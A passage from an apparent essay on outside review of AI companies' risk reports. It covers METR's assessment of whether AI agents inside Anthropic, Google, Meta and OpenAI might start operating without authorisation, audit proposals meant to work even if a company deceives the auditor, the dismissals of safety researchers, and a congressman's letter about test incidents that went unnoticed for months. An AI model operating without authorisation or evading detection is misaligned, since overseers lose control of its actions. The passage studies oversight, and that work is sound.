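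Specialists can add technical criticism. MCNAIR (2026), an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's judgement about the chemical and biological risks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. To the group's knowledge, the newest automated test for the more serious of these risks dated from May 2026. It recommended that Anthropic develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants, and arrange independent risk assessments.

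Outside readers of a risk report can show that its argument has a gap, but usually cannot find out whether private evidence fills it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### When the outsider writes the assessment

METR reversed the roles in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, by setting the question and writing the argument itself. It assessed the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start to operate without authorisation. The companies took part voluntarily in this pilot, which covered one month from 16 February.

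This avoids starting from the company's own account. An outsider can also put the same question to several companies and compare the answers, which is impossible when each company writes about the dangers it considers important. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR had judged someone else's redactions, but here it told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions.

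METR could still miss a danger it had not thought of, and it depended on the companies to answer truthfully. An outside assessment also cannot replace the work Lord Cullen wanted offshore operators to do to assure themselves that their operations were safe. If METR does all the thinking, the companies may learn its conclusions without understanding their own systems any better. A company's own report and an outside assessment therefore work best together, but few organisations can do outside assessments. METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in the same weeks that it was assessing all four companies.

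*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for third parties to go beyond reading and questioning AI companies' claims about safety and security. They would verify the claims, using deep and secure access to private information, and judge the companies' practices against standards. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

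The difference between a review and an audit would have mattered for the contractor platforms. A reviewer who reads that filters protect the models can ask whether this is true on every platform, whereas an auditor could send test requests through each one and check the responses. Such an audit needs more staff than a review, and companies would have to trust the auditor with some of their most valuable secrets.

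### Who may talk to the reviewer

Outside review also depends on employees who are free to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

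Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record does not settle who is right, because it does not show what information the researchers passed on or what rules they had agreed to. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that made it hard to give METR honest answers. A company and its reviewer could avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before the review begins, which employees may discuss what. Anthropic did something similar in the pilot when it allowed METR to contact employees privately for interviews about the checklist.

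### Officials as readers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic, and one reviewer, METR, and Anthropic agreed to each review. Anthropic may have been unusually willing to show its weaknesses, and METR had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because it needed the company's cooperation. Companies that refuse outside review leave no comparable record.

There is even less evidence about how regulators read these documents. The AI Office may receive more complete arguments than any outside reviewer, and California's emergency services office receives summaries that the public cannot request. But there is little public record of whether officials have ever sent a document back, or whether they look for missing hazards, as METR tried to, or mainly check that every required heading is there.

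One exchange gives a rough idea of what an official might ask. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, replied by letter to Anthropic's written answers about incidents during tests of its models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He noted that the earliest incident had happened in April 2026 and gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had begun to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He concluded that nothing in the answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

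These were answers to a politician's questions, but the same method would work on a risk report. A reader needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask when something happened, when the company noticed and what prompted it to look. Anthropic's policy guarantees that a risk report is complete only up to its coverage date. For the August report, that date was eight days before that review of transcripts began.
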